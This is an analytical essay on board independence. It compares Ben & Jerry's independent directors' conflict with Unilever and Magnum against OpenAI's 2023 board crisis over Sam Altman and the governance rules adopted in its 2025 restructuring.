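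The directors of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation paraphrase some of the allegations, in hostile terms, in *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). These include a breach of confidentiality over Unilever's dealings with Stever and an objection to being interviewed during the audit.

The owner had some contractual basis for asking questions. The merger agreement guaranteed the company's charitable contributions for only ten years. After that, they depended on the foundation's activities and performance remaining "reasonably acceptable to Unilever", and on its trustees not disparaging the company. Mittal also had an obvious potential conflict of interest, because she was both a foundation trustee and a member of Ben & Jerry's board, which decides how much of the company's charitable money goes to the foundation.

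The directors reply that this was the first audit in 24 years, that Unilever demanded it only after they had expanded their lawsuit, and that it found no wrongdoing. They also allege that Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent post at a new nonprofit if she resigned and the directors dropped the case, and threatened to publicise the allegations if she refused. They say Unilever never gave them the audit report. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the owner found serious misconduct or was looking for a pretext, though the timing makes a pretext hard to dismiss.

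### Removal by eligibility rule

Under the merger agreement, the owner could remove Mittal only if a majority of the Class I directors asked, whatever the audit found. Magnum instead changed the eligibility rules. On December 15, 2025, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year term limit that counted past service. FoodBev reported that three directors, Mittal, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, learned that they were ineligible.

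Directors also had to sign a new code of conduct that, according to the brief, would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. By January 23, 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026).

According to The Shelby Report (2025), Ben & Jerry's said the changes brought its board into line with Magnum's policies, the merger agreement and standard governance codes. In court, the owner argued that it had amended the bylaws lawfully, that the amendments codified existing requirements, and that the directors had waived their objections. It could also point out that the agreement obliges every director to follow Unilever's code of business conduct. It would be odd if a director who broke that code could be removed only when her own allies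 asked for it.

The directors respond that a disqualification that ends a director's service is a removal. The agreement sets no term limit for Class I directors. Its definition of "Ineligible Director" covers only people who were on the board in April 2000 and acted against the takeover in specified ways, such as refusing to sell their shares.

The directors seem to have the stronger argument, because the ban on removal would not protect them if the owner could add any ground for disqualification by amending the bylaws. The agreement itself was much harder to change, because amending a provision that a director can enforce requires that director's signature.

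None of the new criteria mentioned the social mission, and in another setting they might look like good governance. The longest-serving directors at Ben & Jerry's were among the owner's most persistent opponents, although many governance codes treat long service as a threat to independence, on the theory that directors grow close to the managers they supervise. The first directors to reach a term limit are often independent directors who joined before the chief executive, the group that Coles and colleagues linked to closer monitoring.

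A broad conflict-of-interest rule can also disqualify many of the obvious candidates, because people who care about a mission often hold posts at charities that share it. Mittal's seat at the foundation was a good reason to keep her out of votes on its funding, but a weaker reason to remove her from the board.

Chris Miller's case also shows how much a director's eligibility depends on who writes the rules and when. The Class I directors nominated him for a vacant seat after he had spent seventeen years at Ben & Jerry's and run its social mission work. According to the brief, ter Kulve welcomed the appointment as "excellent news", but days later Magnum rejected Miller under bylaws it had amended in the meantime. Miller would probably also have failed the NYSE's three-year test for former employees.

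### The 2026 ruling and the new board

The foundation said it joined the lawsuit in March 2026 because Magnum had stopped funding it. Magnum replied that it remained committed to the foundation and that its governance changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

On August 21, eight months after Mittal's removal, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth, all concerning the company's political activism, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He held that the Class I directors and the foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, because the agreement's exhaustive list of the board's powers does not include that right. Castel acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority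 the agreement gives the board. Because the directors could not bring the claim, his ruling leaves open whether Unilever was entitled to block the statements.

The former directors can still challenge the eligibility rules, which fits the agreement's express right to sue over removals. Claims about unpaid settlement money also survived, and Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant. If the directors win, a court could in principle order the company to reinstate them, since the agreement provides for injunctions. But by then they will have been off the board for a long time, and Magnum has been able to run the company without them.

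Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Wells-Spackman (2026) quotes Cohen's objection that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement".

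Under the agreement, Class I directors choose their own successors, but the clause does not provide for a time when none are left. The agreement did cover vacancies in the few months before the merger closed, when the remaining directors were to fill them with people unconnected to Unilever.

The new directors have relevant experience, which *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) lists as environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. They may prove committed to defending the mission, but their predecessors did not choose them, and they have seen what happened to the last directors who fought the owner.

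Ben & Jerry's still takes political positions under Magnum. A spokesperson told Food Processing in September 2026 (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*) that the company had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and had criticised the Trump administration over postal voting. Cohen maintains that the brand has shied away from criticism. Both could be right, because an owner can allow much activism and still block the statements it expects to be most damaging.

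In October, the founders were exploring a deal to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. The deal would need Magnum's approval, and Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

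## OpenAI's nonprofit board up to November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive themselves, whereas Unilever only had to consult Ben & Jerry's independent directors about the chief executive and could ignore their advice. No shareholder could vote OpenAI's directors out for dismissing the chief executive, because the nonprofit controlled the company and its board chose its own members. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

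### The rules of 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could receive returns only up to a cap, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion.

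The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and two rules dealt with directors who had money in it:

- Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time.
- Where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, only directors without a stake could vote. This covered any decision about payouts to investors and employees.

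Both rules concern equity, which the NYSE mostly ignores. Neither mentions employment, the NYSE's most basic test of independence, so an executive on a full salary could vote on everything as long as he held no stake.

The voting rule looks more useful than the cap on numbers, because it excludes conflicted directors from a decision. But OpenAI's only example of a conflict was payouts, and the company did not name anyone to decide which other decisions involved one. A product release can enrich investors and endanger the public, so one could argue that directors with stakes should never have voted on releases. A director with a stake could answer that a good product serves both investors and the mission.

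OpenAI also required every investor and employee to sign an agreement that the partnership's duty to its charter, which set out its mission, came before their returns. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

### Three outsiders and three employees

In March 2019 the board had eight members. Three worked for OpenAI and five were outsiders, although one of the five, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that had invested in the partnership. By early 2023 the board had nine members, six of them outsiders. Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left within a few months of one another, and the board did not replace them.

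The remaining six were, in the count of an article headed *Non-profit motives*, three co-founders and three independent members:

| Director | Position in November 2023 | OpenAI employee | Financial stake | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes | None held directly, according to OpenAI | No |
| Greg Brockman | President, and chair of the board | Yes | Yes | No |
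| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | No | None, according to OpenAI | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | None, according to OpenAI | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | No | None, according to OpenAI | Yes |

OpenAI said on its website at the time that most of the board was independent and that independent directors held no equity. Only three of the six directors were not employees, so the claim of a majority was wrong if independence meant not working for OpenAI. It was arguable if the only test was equity, because Altman had no direct stake and would have been the fourth independent director, though that test oddly treats a chief executive as independent of management.

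Fortune (2023) reported that no member of the board was allowed a financial interest in OpenAI. This rule is stricter than the 2019 wording and conflicts with what came out in court. According to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), Sutskever's stake is now worth roughly $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, so he presumably had a stake while he was a director.

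If the three OpenAI employees on the board counted as insiders, the board would have exceeded California's cap on insiders and failed to meet the NYSE's requirement for an independent majority. But neither rule necessarily applied to OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit with no listed shares.

The departures mattered more for their effect on votes than for their effect on how directors were classified. Six outsiders on a nine-seat board could have dismissed the chief executive without any employee's vote, while three on a six-seat board could only tie. The timing also fits Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, in which boards tend to lose independence after a run of success. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Altman was harder to replace than ever.

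### The directors' complaints

Sutskever gave the outside directors their fourth vote and had also collected much of the evidence. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, and he wrote a 52-page document at the directors' request. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed in court that the document accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, he was frightened enough of Altman to send his material as disappearing messages.

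Toner has given the most specific list of what the board did not know. PYMNTS reports three of her examples from a podcast interview in May 2024, and Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* adds the fourth:

- The board found out about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, after it had happened.
- Altman did not disclose his involvement with the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies.
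- He gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions.
- He lied to other directors while trying to push Toner off the board.

Others have supported parts of this. Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the directors voiced "extreme concern" that nobody had consulted them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

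Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

The ChatGPT episode also reflects badly on the board. Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of the launch from screenshots, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The directors controlled the company and could have required their approval for major releases. They apparently waited another year to act on their distrust, while the same person continued to decide what they heard.

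The directors also seem to have had no staff of their own to check what Sam Altman told them. A lawyer for Elon Musk, who later sued OpenAI, said the nonprofit had no employees from 2018 to 2024. The lawyer had an interest in making the nonprofit look like a shell, but if he was right, the directors had no help supervising the company except from people who worked for it.

### Five days in November

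On Friday, November 17, the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman was supposed to stay on as president but quit the same day. By his account, as Fan and Nguyen relate, the only member of the management team who knew beforehand was Murati, whom the board had picked as interim chief executive.

In its public explanation, the board said that after a "deliberative review process" it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later quoted those words to California's Attorney General. An investor told Fortune that the board had not informed investors. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called the episode "amateur city" and testified that he never received a clear explanation.

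Altman went home and set up what he described to *The New Yorker* as a "sort of government-in-exile". He was on the phone for more than twelve hours a day. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

Three things then made the directors' position very difficult.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Nadella offered Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them jobs in a new Microsoft subsidiary. He said in court that he was trying to prevent OpenAI's collapse. The offer meant that staff could leave on Monday and carry on with much the same work.

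More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees warned in a signed letter that they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also wrote that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The signatories meant this as an accusation. The position is defensible for directors of a charity whose purpose is safe AI, but accepting it would require a good deal of argument.

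Many of the people signing the letter also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and losing Altman put that sale in doubt.

Murati, whom the board had put in charge, wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, though she had her own complaints about him and had discussed his conduct with Sutskever at length. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The board replaced her over the weekend with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

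The remaining directors also talked to Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's 2019 declaration that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. But Sutskever was "not excited" by the idea, and the merger did not happen.

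By Monday Sutskever had changed sides and signed the employees' letter, and he later voted to bring Altman back. He testified, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

A company lawyer put further pressure on the remaining directors. Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* the next month that the lawyer had warned them they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. That would be a serious warning in an ordinary business, but Toner answered that OpenAI's directors served a nonprofit mission, which came first.

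Late on November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, initially without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and still sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Courthouse News reports that the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw text messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed possible directors. Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and Nadella approved the new one.

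Altman said under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. This is formally correct, because nobody overrode the directors' legal authority and every step in the reversal needed their consent.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself. The main findings were these:

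- The cause was a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman.
- The dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.
- The board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.
- The board moved on a compressed timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
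- It believed that the dismissal would reduce management problems and did not expect to destabilise the company.

The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

Toner and McCauley replied the same day that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, and that they had told the investigators so. In *The Economist* that May, they complained that OpenAI had given few specifics for its conclusion and had withheld the report from employees, the press and the public. They also argued more generally that companies like OpenAI cannot be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. When Toner gave her podcast interview the same month, OpenAI relied on the review in its response.

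The findings do not really vindicate either side. Boards often dismiss chief executives whose conduct does not *require* dismissal, and they can have good reason to do so. The summary also omits whether Altman misled the directors, which is the most important question for oversight. WilmerHale may have answered it in the report. Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee that supervised the review, owed their board seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so their decision to publish only a summary was bound to attract suspicion, even if the investigation was thorough.

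### Musk v. Altman

Much of the directors' evidence became public through a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 over a separate issue. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission and enriched themselves. Two claims against OpenAI and its founders went to the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

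According to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit. He also sought damages for the nonprofit, which reporters put at $130 billion to $180 billion. OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit company himself and sued only after failing to control it. Sutskever's testimony helped OpenAI on this point. He said Musk had not objected to a for-profit structure but had insisted on control and most of the economic interest (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

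After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims on May 18, 2026. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form because they found that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The limit was three years. The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

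No court has therefore decided whether Altman misled the board or whether OpenAI broke its charitable trust. The trial is useful for its sworn testimony, but the witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies. Sutskever's account is perhaps the most persuasive, because he held billions of dollars in OpenAI shares that could have lost value if he damaged its chief executive.

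At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an outside expert on what a nonprofit's board should do, at $1,500 an hour. He told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a board's most important duties, and that a board may properly dismiss one who does not advance the mission. He considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to give directors incomplete or unreliable information. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was necessary. Schizer said that if this was true, the board could not tolerate it, even if the model proved safe. He was assuming facts supplied by Musk's side, so his testimony supports the standard the directors applied to Altman but does not confirm their account of what he did.

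Schizer was more critical of the board's handling of money. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, before the dismissal, and obtained better financial terms. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return, and he objected to the 2025 restructuring for the same reason. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford, to which Schizer said it could have had more.

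### Candour or safety

There is little evidence for the common account of these events, in which a safety-minded board tried to stop a reckless company. The board's statement was about candour. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Shear, whom the same directors had appointed, said publicly that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion.

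Safety and the board's oversight of the chief executive are hard to separate at a company like OpenAI. One of Toner's complaints was that Altman had misinformed the board about safety procedures. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board's oversight was meaningful at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. In an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner said that the directors' job was to make sure the company did the right thing, but that they did not get the information they needed and could not do the job without trusting the chief executive. She now wants AI companies to let independent auditors test their systems and check that the companies do what they claim, which would give directors a source of information other than the chief executive.

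The dispute was about candour, which mattered to these directors largely because they could not judge safety without it. But no product release depended on their decision, and nobody asked them to choose between a dangerous model and the revenue from it. They came closest to such a choice after the dismissal, when they considered a merger that could have cost investors heavily.

### Why the directors gave way

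A popular explanation among lawyers is that the board had full legal power but no practical power. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return as CEO to Microsoft's role as a "powerful investor-supplier" and to an irreplaceable workforce. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman likewise acknowledged that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

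The three outside directors lost even though they held a majority of the board from Friday to Tuesday. The board had four members after Altman's dismissal, so the three still outnumbered Sutskever when he changed his mind. They could have refused to resign, kept Shear as interim CEO and let the staff leave.

Critics argue instead that the directors wasted a legitimate power through poor preparation. This criticism has much merit. The directors installed an interim chief executive without making sure that she supported the dismissal. They had a 52-page document but gave the public a single vague reason. They appear not to have foreseen that OpenAI's largest investor would hire the man they had fired. Even Sutskever conceded that the process "seemed rushed".

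The directors kept their plans secret before the vote because they believed Altman would do everything he could to stop them if warned, and his conduct that weekend suggests they were right. This did not justify their silence after the vote. By Friday afternoon Altman knew the board's plans, and the staff were hearing mostly from him. The directors may have wanted to protect the executives who had complained, or to avoid a lawsuit, but an anonymised account of two or three incidents would still have given employees some evidence for judging the decision.

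A fuller explanation might not have been enough. Murati already knew a great deal about the complaints and agreed with some of them, but she still wanted Altman to stay because she thought the danger to the company outweighed his faults. Other employees might have reasoned the same way after reading all 52 pages.

Employees who expected to sell shares within weeks stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI broke up. The letter's signatories also had friends, jobs and research to protect, and some doubtless thought the board was wrong, so nobody can say how many would have signed without the share sale. The 2019 paperwork required employees to accept that the mission came before their returns. That could help defeat a lawsuit by someone who had lost money, but it could not make employees stay.

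Board size explains less than it seems to. On a full board of nine, the outsiders would not have had to depend on Sutskever, but the three directors who had left might not have voted with them. One of the three, Hoffman, also sat on Microsoft's board. Five votes out of nine could have been harder to find than four out of six, and a larger board would have been more likely to leak.

The 2019 voting rule would not have changed much either. If dismissing the chief executive counted as a conflict between investors' interests and the mission, Brockman and Sutskever could not have voted and the three outsiders would have faced only Altman, but they got a majority without the rule. The rule applies more naturally to the reinstatement, when investors and employees were demanding a particular result and Sutskever, who held a large stake in the company, voted. But the three directors without stakes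 also agreed to that deal.

The board's independence seems to have worked. Research on listed companies suggests that boards rarely act against a successful chief executive, but these directors dismissed Altman at the height of his success. None of the three outsiders depended on him for a salary. McCauley and D'Angelo had joined the board before OpenAI LP existed, which makes them similar to the directors Coles and colleagues associated with closer monitoring, although Altman was already a director when they joined and may have had a say in choosing them.

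The three outside directors could not have removed Sam Altman without Ilya Sutskever, who supplied the evidence and the fourth vote. Sutskever was a salaried co-founder with a fortune in OpenAI stock, and would fail almost every independence test in use. He knew what was happening inside the company because he worked there. He was also the first of the four to back down, and the only one whose colleagues, job and shares were all at OpenAI.

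Replacing the directors also changed what the board knew about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. Taylor and Summers had spent their long careers outside OpenAI, and the 2019 rules required only that most of the board have no stake in the partnership.

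## OpenAI's board rules since the 2025 restructuring

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had legal authority over everything OpenAI did. Since October 2025, the nonprofit has had fewer powers over the business, though some of them are more precise than before, and two state governments can enforce them.

OpenAI first proposed to end nonprofit control. Under its plan of December 2024, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and spend money on health care, education and science. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and worked on it with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 the nonprofit's board changed course, and OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that the nonprofit would stay in control.

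The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware agreed not to object, subject to about 20 conditions. California's conditions are in a short contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Jennings put largely the same terms in a "Statement of No Objection", which the Delaware Department of Justice summarises in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

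### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, as long as it keeps its special class of stock, Class N. It can also remove directors, but others share that power. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign of lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, cites a clause in the company's charter that lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

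In practice, stockholders would find it difficult to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had 26 percent of the equity, Microsoft had about 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47 percent. If votes follow those holdings, removal would need Microsoft's support and about 40 of the other investors' and employees' 47 percentage points. On the current nine-seat board, stockholders could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Still, a director who repeatedly costs investors money has some reason to worry about being removed.

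The OpenAI Foundation needs only a vote of its own board to remove a company director. This is quicker than the process the Novo Nordisk Foundation used in 2025, which required a shareholder meeting.

OpenAI's chief executive may now be harder to dismiss than in 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter item, reports an analysis by the law professor David Schizer. According to Schizer, the October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Schizer was a paid witness for Elon Musk against OpenAI, but the wording of bylaws is fairly easy to check, and OpenAI's lawyers had strong reason to correct a mistake.

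If he is right, six of the eight non-employee directors must now agree to dismiss the chief executive, so three can block a dismissal. The Foundation could get around them by removing directors from the company's board, which takes the votes of six of its own eleven directors unless its bylaws require more. Suppose four of the company's non-employee directors want a dismissal, and the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board agree with them. Those six could remove two of the four objectors. The original four would then be two thirds of the remaining six non-employee directors, enough to dismiss the chief executive. This would be legal, but slower and more conspicuous than the vote of November 2023, which the directors who carried it out were anxious to keep secret until it was over.

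The Foundation also has approval rights over six kinds of company decision:

- amending the company's governance guidelines;
- changing its mission;
- selling the company or its material assets;
- issuing more Class N stock;
- creating other stock that can vote for directors, with exceptions for one existing class;
- changing the charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

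The Foundation's consent rights protect the structure well. A future chief executive could not do what OpenAI proposed in 2024 without the Foundation's written consent. They do not cover budgets, most fundraising, commercial contracts or the choice of chief executive, which the company's board decides. The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N stock, so the rights last only as long as it is willing to keep them.

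### The mission-only rule

OpenAI's charter sets aside the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors for "safety and security issues". On these issues, directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

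Suppose a three-month delay for extra testing would cost $2 billion in sales. Directors at most PBCs may weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it. An investor who sued them over the lost money would have a weak case, since the charter forbids them to consider it.

The rule still allows some arguments for speed. A director could argue that an early release helps sick people sooner, that revenue pays for safety research, or that a less careful competitor will otherwise take the lead. All of these concern the mission, and some might be correct. It would also be hard to catch a director who was really thinking about the share price, because the rule governs reasons and directors can usually find an acceptable one. Not For Private Gain proposes that the Attorneys General require written records made at the time of each major decision, which would help somewhat.

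OpenAI has not published its interpretation of what counts as a safety issue. A decision to release a model with dangerous capabilities clearly counts, but a military contract or a campaign against a safety bill might not. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying. OpenAI's 2019 voting rule had a similar gap.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

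OpenAI has written thresholds for judging whether a model is too risky to release. The committee can block a release even if the model meets them. This power matters because company staff write and apply the thresholds, and a committee that could only check whether staff had applied them correctly would add little oversight.

The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company would therefore lack approval if the committee did not act or its vote was tied. But the memorandum defines the right by reference to "current practice" before the restructuring, which outsiders cannot look up, so it is unclear whether every major release needs the committee's approval or only those referred to it.

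The text is clearest about releases. It does not explicitly mention halting a training run or stopping OpenAI's staff from using a model internally. The committee's oversight of "model development" and its general power to require risk reduction might well cover both, but a company lawyer could argue that the committee can do no more than halt a release.

The memorandum also makes it harder than usual for the board to take back the committee's authority. It commits the Foundation to preserving the committee's power to halt releases and requires advance notice to California of any material change to the committee's authority.

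The chair of the SSC must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has held the post since before the restructuring. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote. He also receives the information the company's board regularly gets, and any additional information it receives on safety and security.

As an observer at the company's board meetings, Kolter receives information without owing a duty to the company's investors. However, he is entitled only to the information that management gives the board. In 2022 the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and an observer at their meetings would have learned no more than they did. The Foundation's right to ask for access to the company's research, models and employees partly addresses this weakness.

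Under the memorandum, only the chair of the Safety and Security Committee has to stay off the company's board, so all the other committee members could sit on it.

### Who the directors are

The OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors and the company has nine, after three appointments in 2026. In July the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. In September it added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Like Zico Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

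Not For Private Gain (2026) lists commercial ties for six of the ten directors who were in office before Christiano arrived:

| Director | Foundation board | Company board | Business tie alleged by critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both) | Yes | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman (chief executive) | Yes | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
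| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None listed |
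| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Observer | Not on the list, which predates him |

The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether a director meets the second condition. The memorandum sets no dollar threshold, list of disqualifying family ties or waiting period for former employees, so the standard could be stricter than the NYSE's or much looser, depending on how the directors judge one another.

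The requirement for an independent majority applies only to the company's board. The memorandum sets no such requirement for the board of the Foundation, which appoints the company's board and houses the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). For now this makes little difference because most of the same people sit on both boards.

How many directors are independent depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Foundation (11 directors) | Company (9 directors) |
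|---|---:|---:|
| Not an employee | 10 | 8 |
| Not an interested person, as California defines it | 10 or 11 | 8 |
| No business tie on the critics' list | 5 | 3 |

Only Altman fails the first independence test, because he is the only employee or manager on either board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, but the test does not exclude former employees.

California's definition covers people whom the charity itself has paid for services in the past year, and their close relatives. The cap in section 5227 was not written for a Delaware nonprofit, so this count is hypothetical. Altman would fail the test as a member of the company's board if the company counts as the paying organisation. He might pass as a member of the Foundation's board, because section 5227 does not mention salaries from a subsidiary. OpenAI's published description of its structure does not cover directors'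 pay, so the count assumes that no other director earns consulting fees or has a relative on the payroll. Being an OpenAI customer does not make a director fail the test, because customers pay OpenAI.

The third count produces a minority on both boards. It assumes that the critics' list is correct and that Christiano has no current tie, since the Foundation's announcement mentions only posts in government and at a nonprofit after he left OpenAI in 2021. The critics may have missed ties among the directors they did not list, and some of the ties they did list may be too small to matter.

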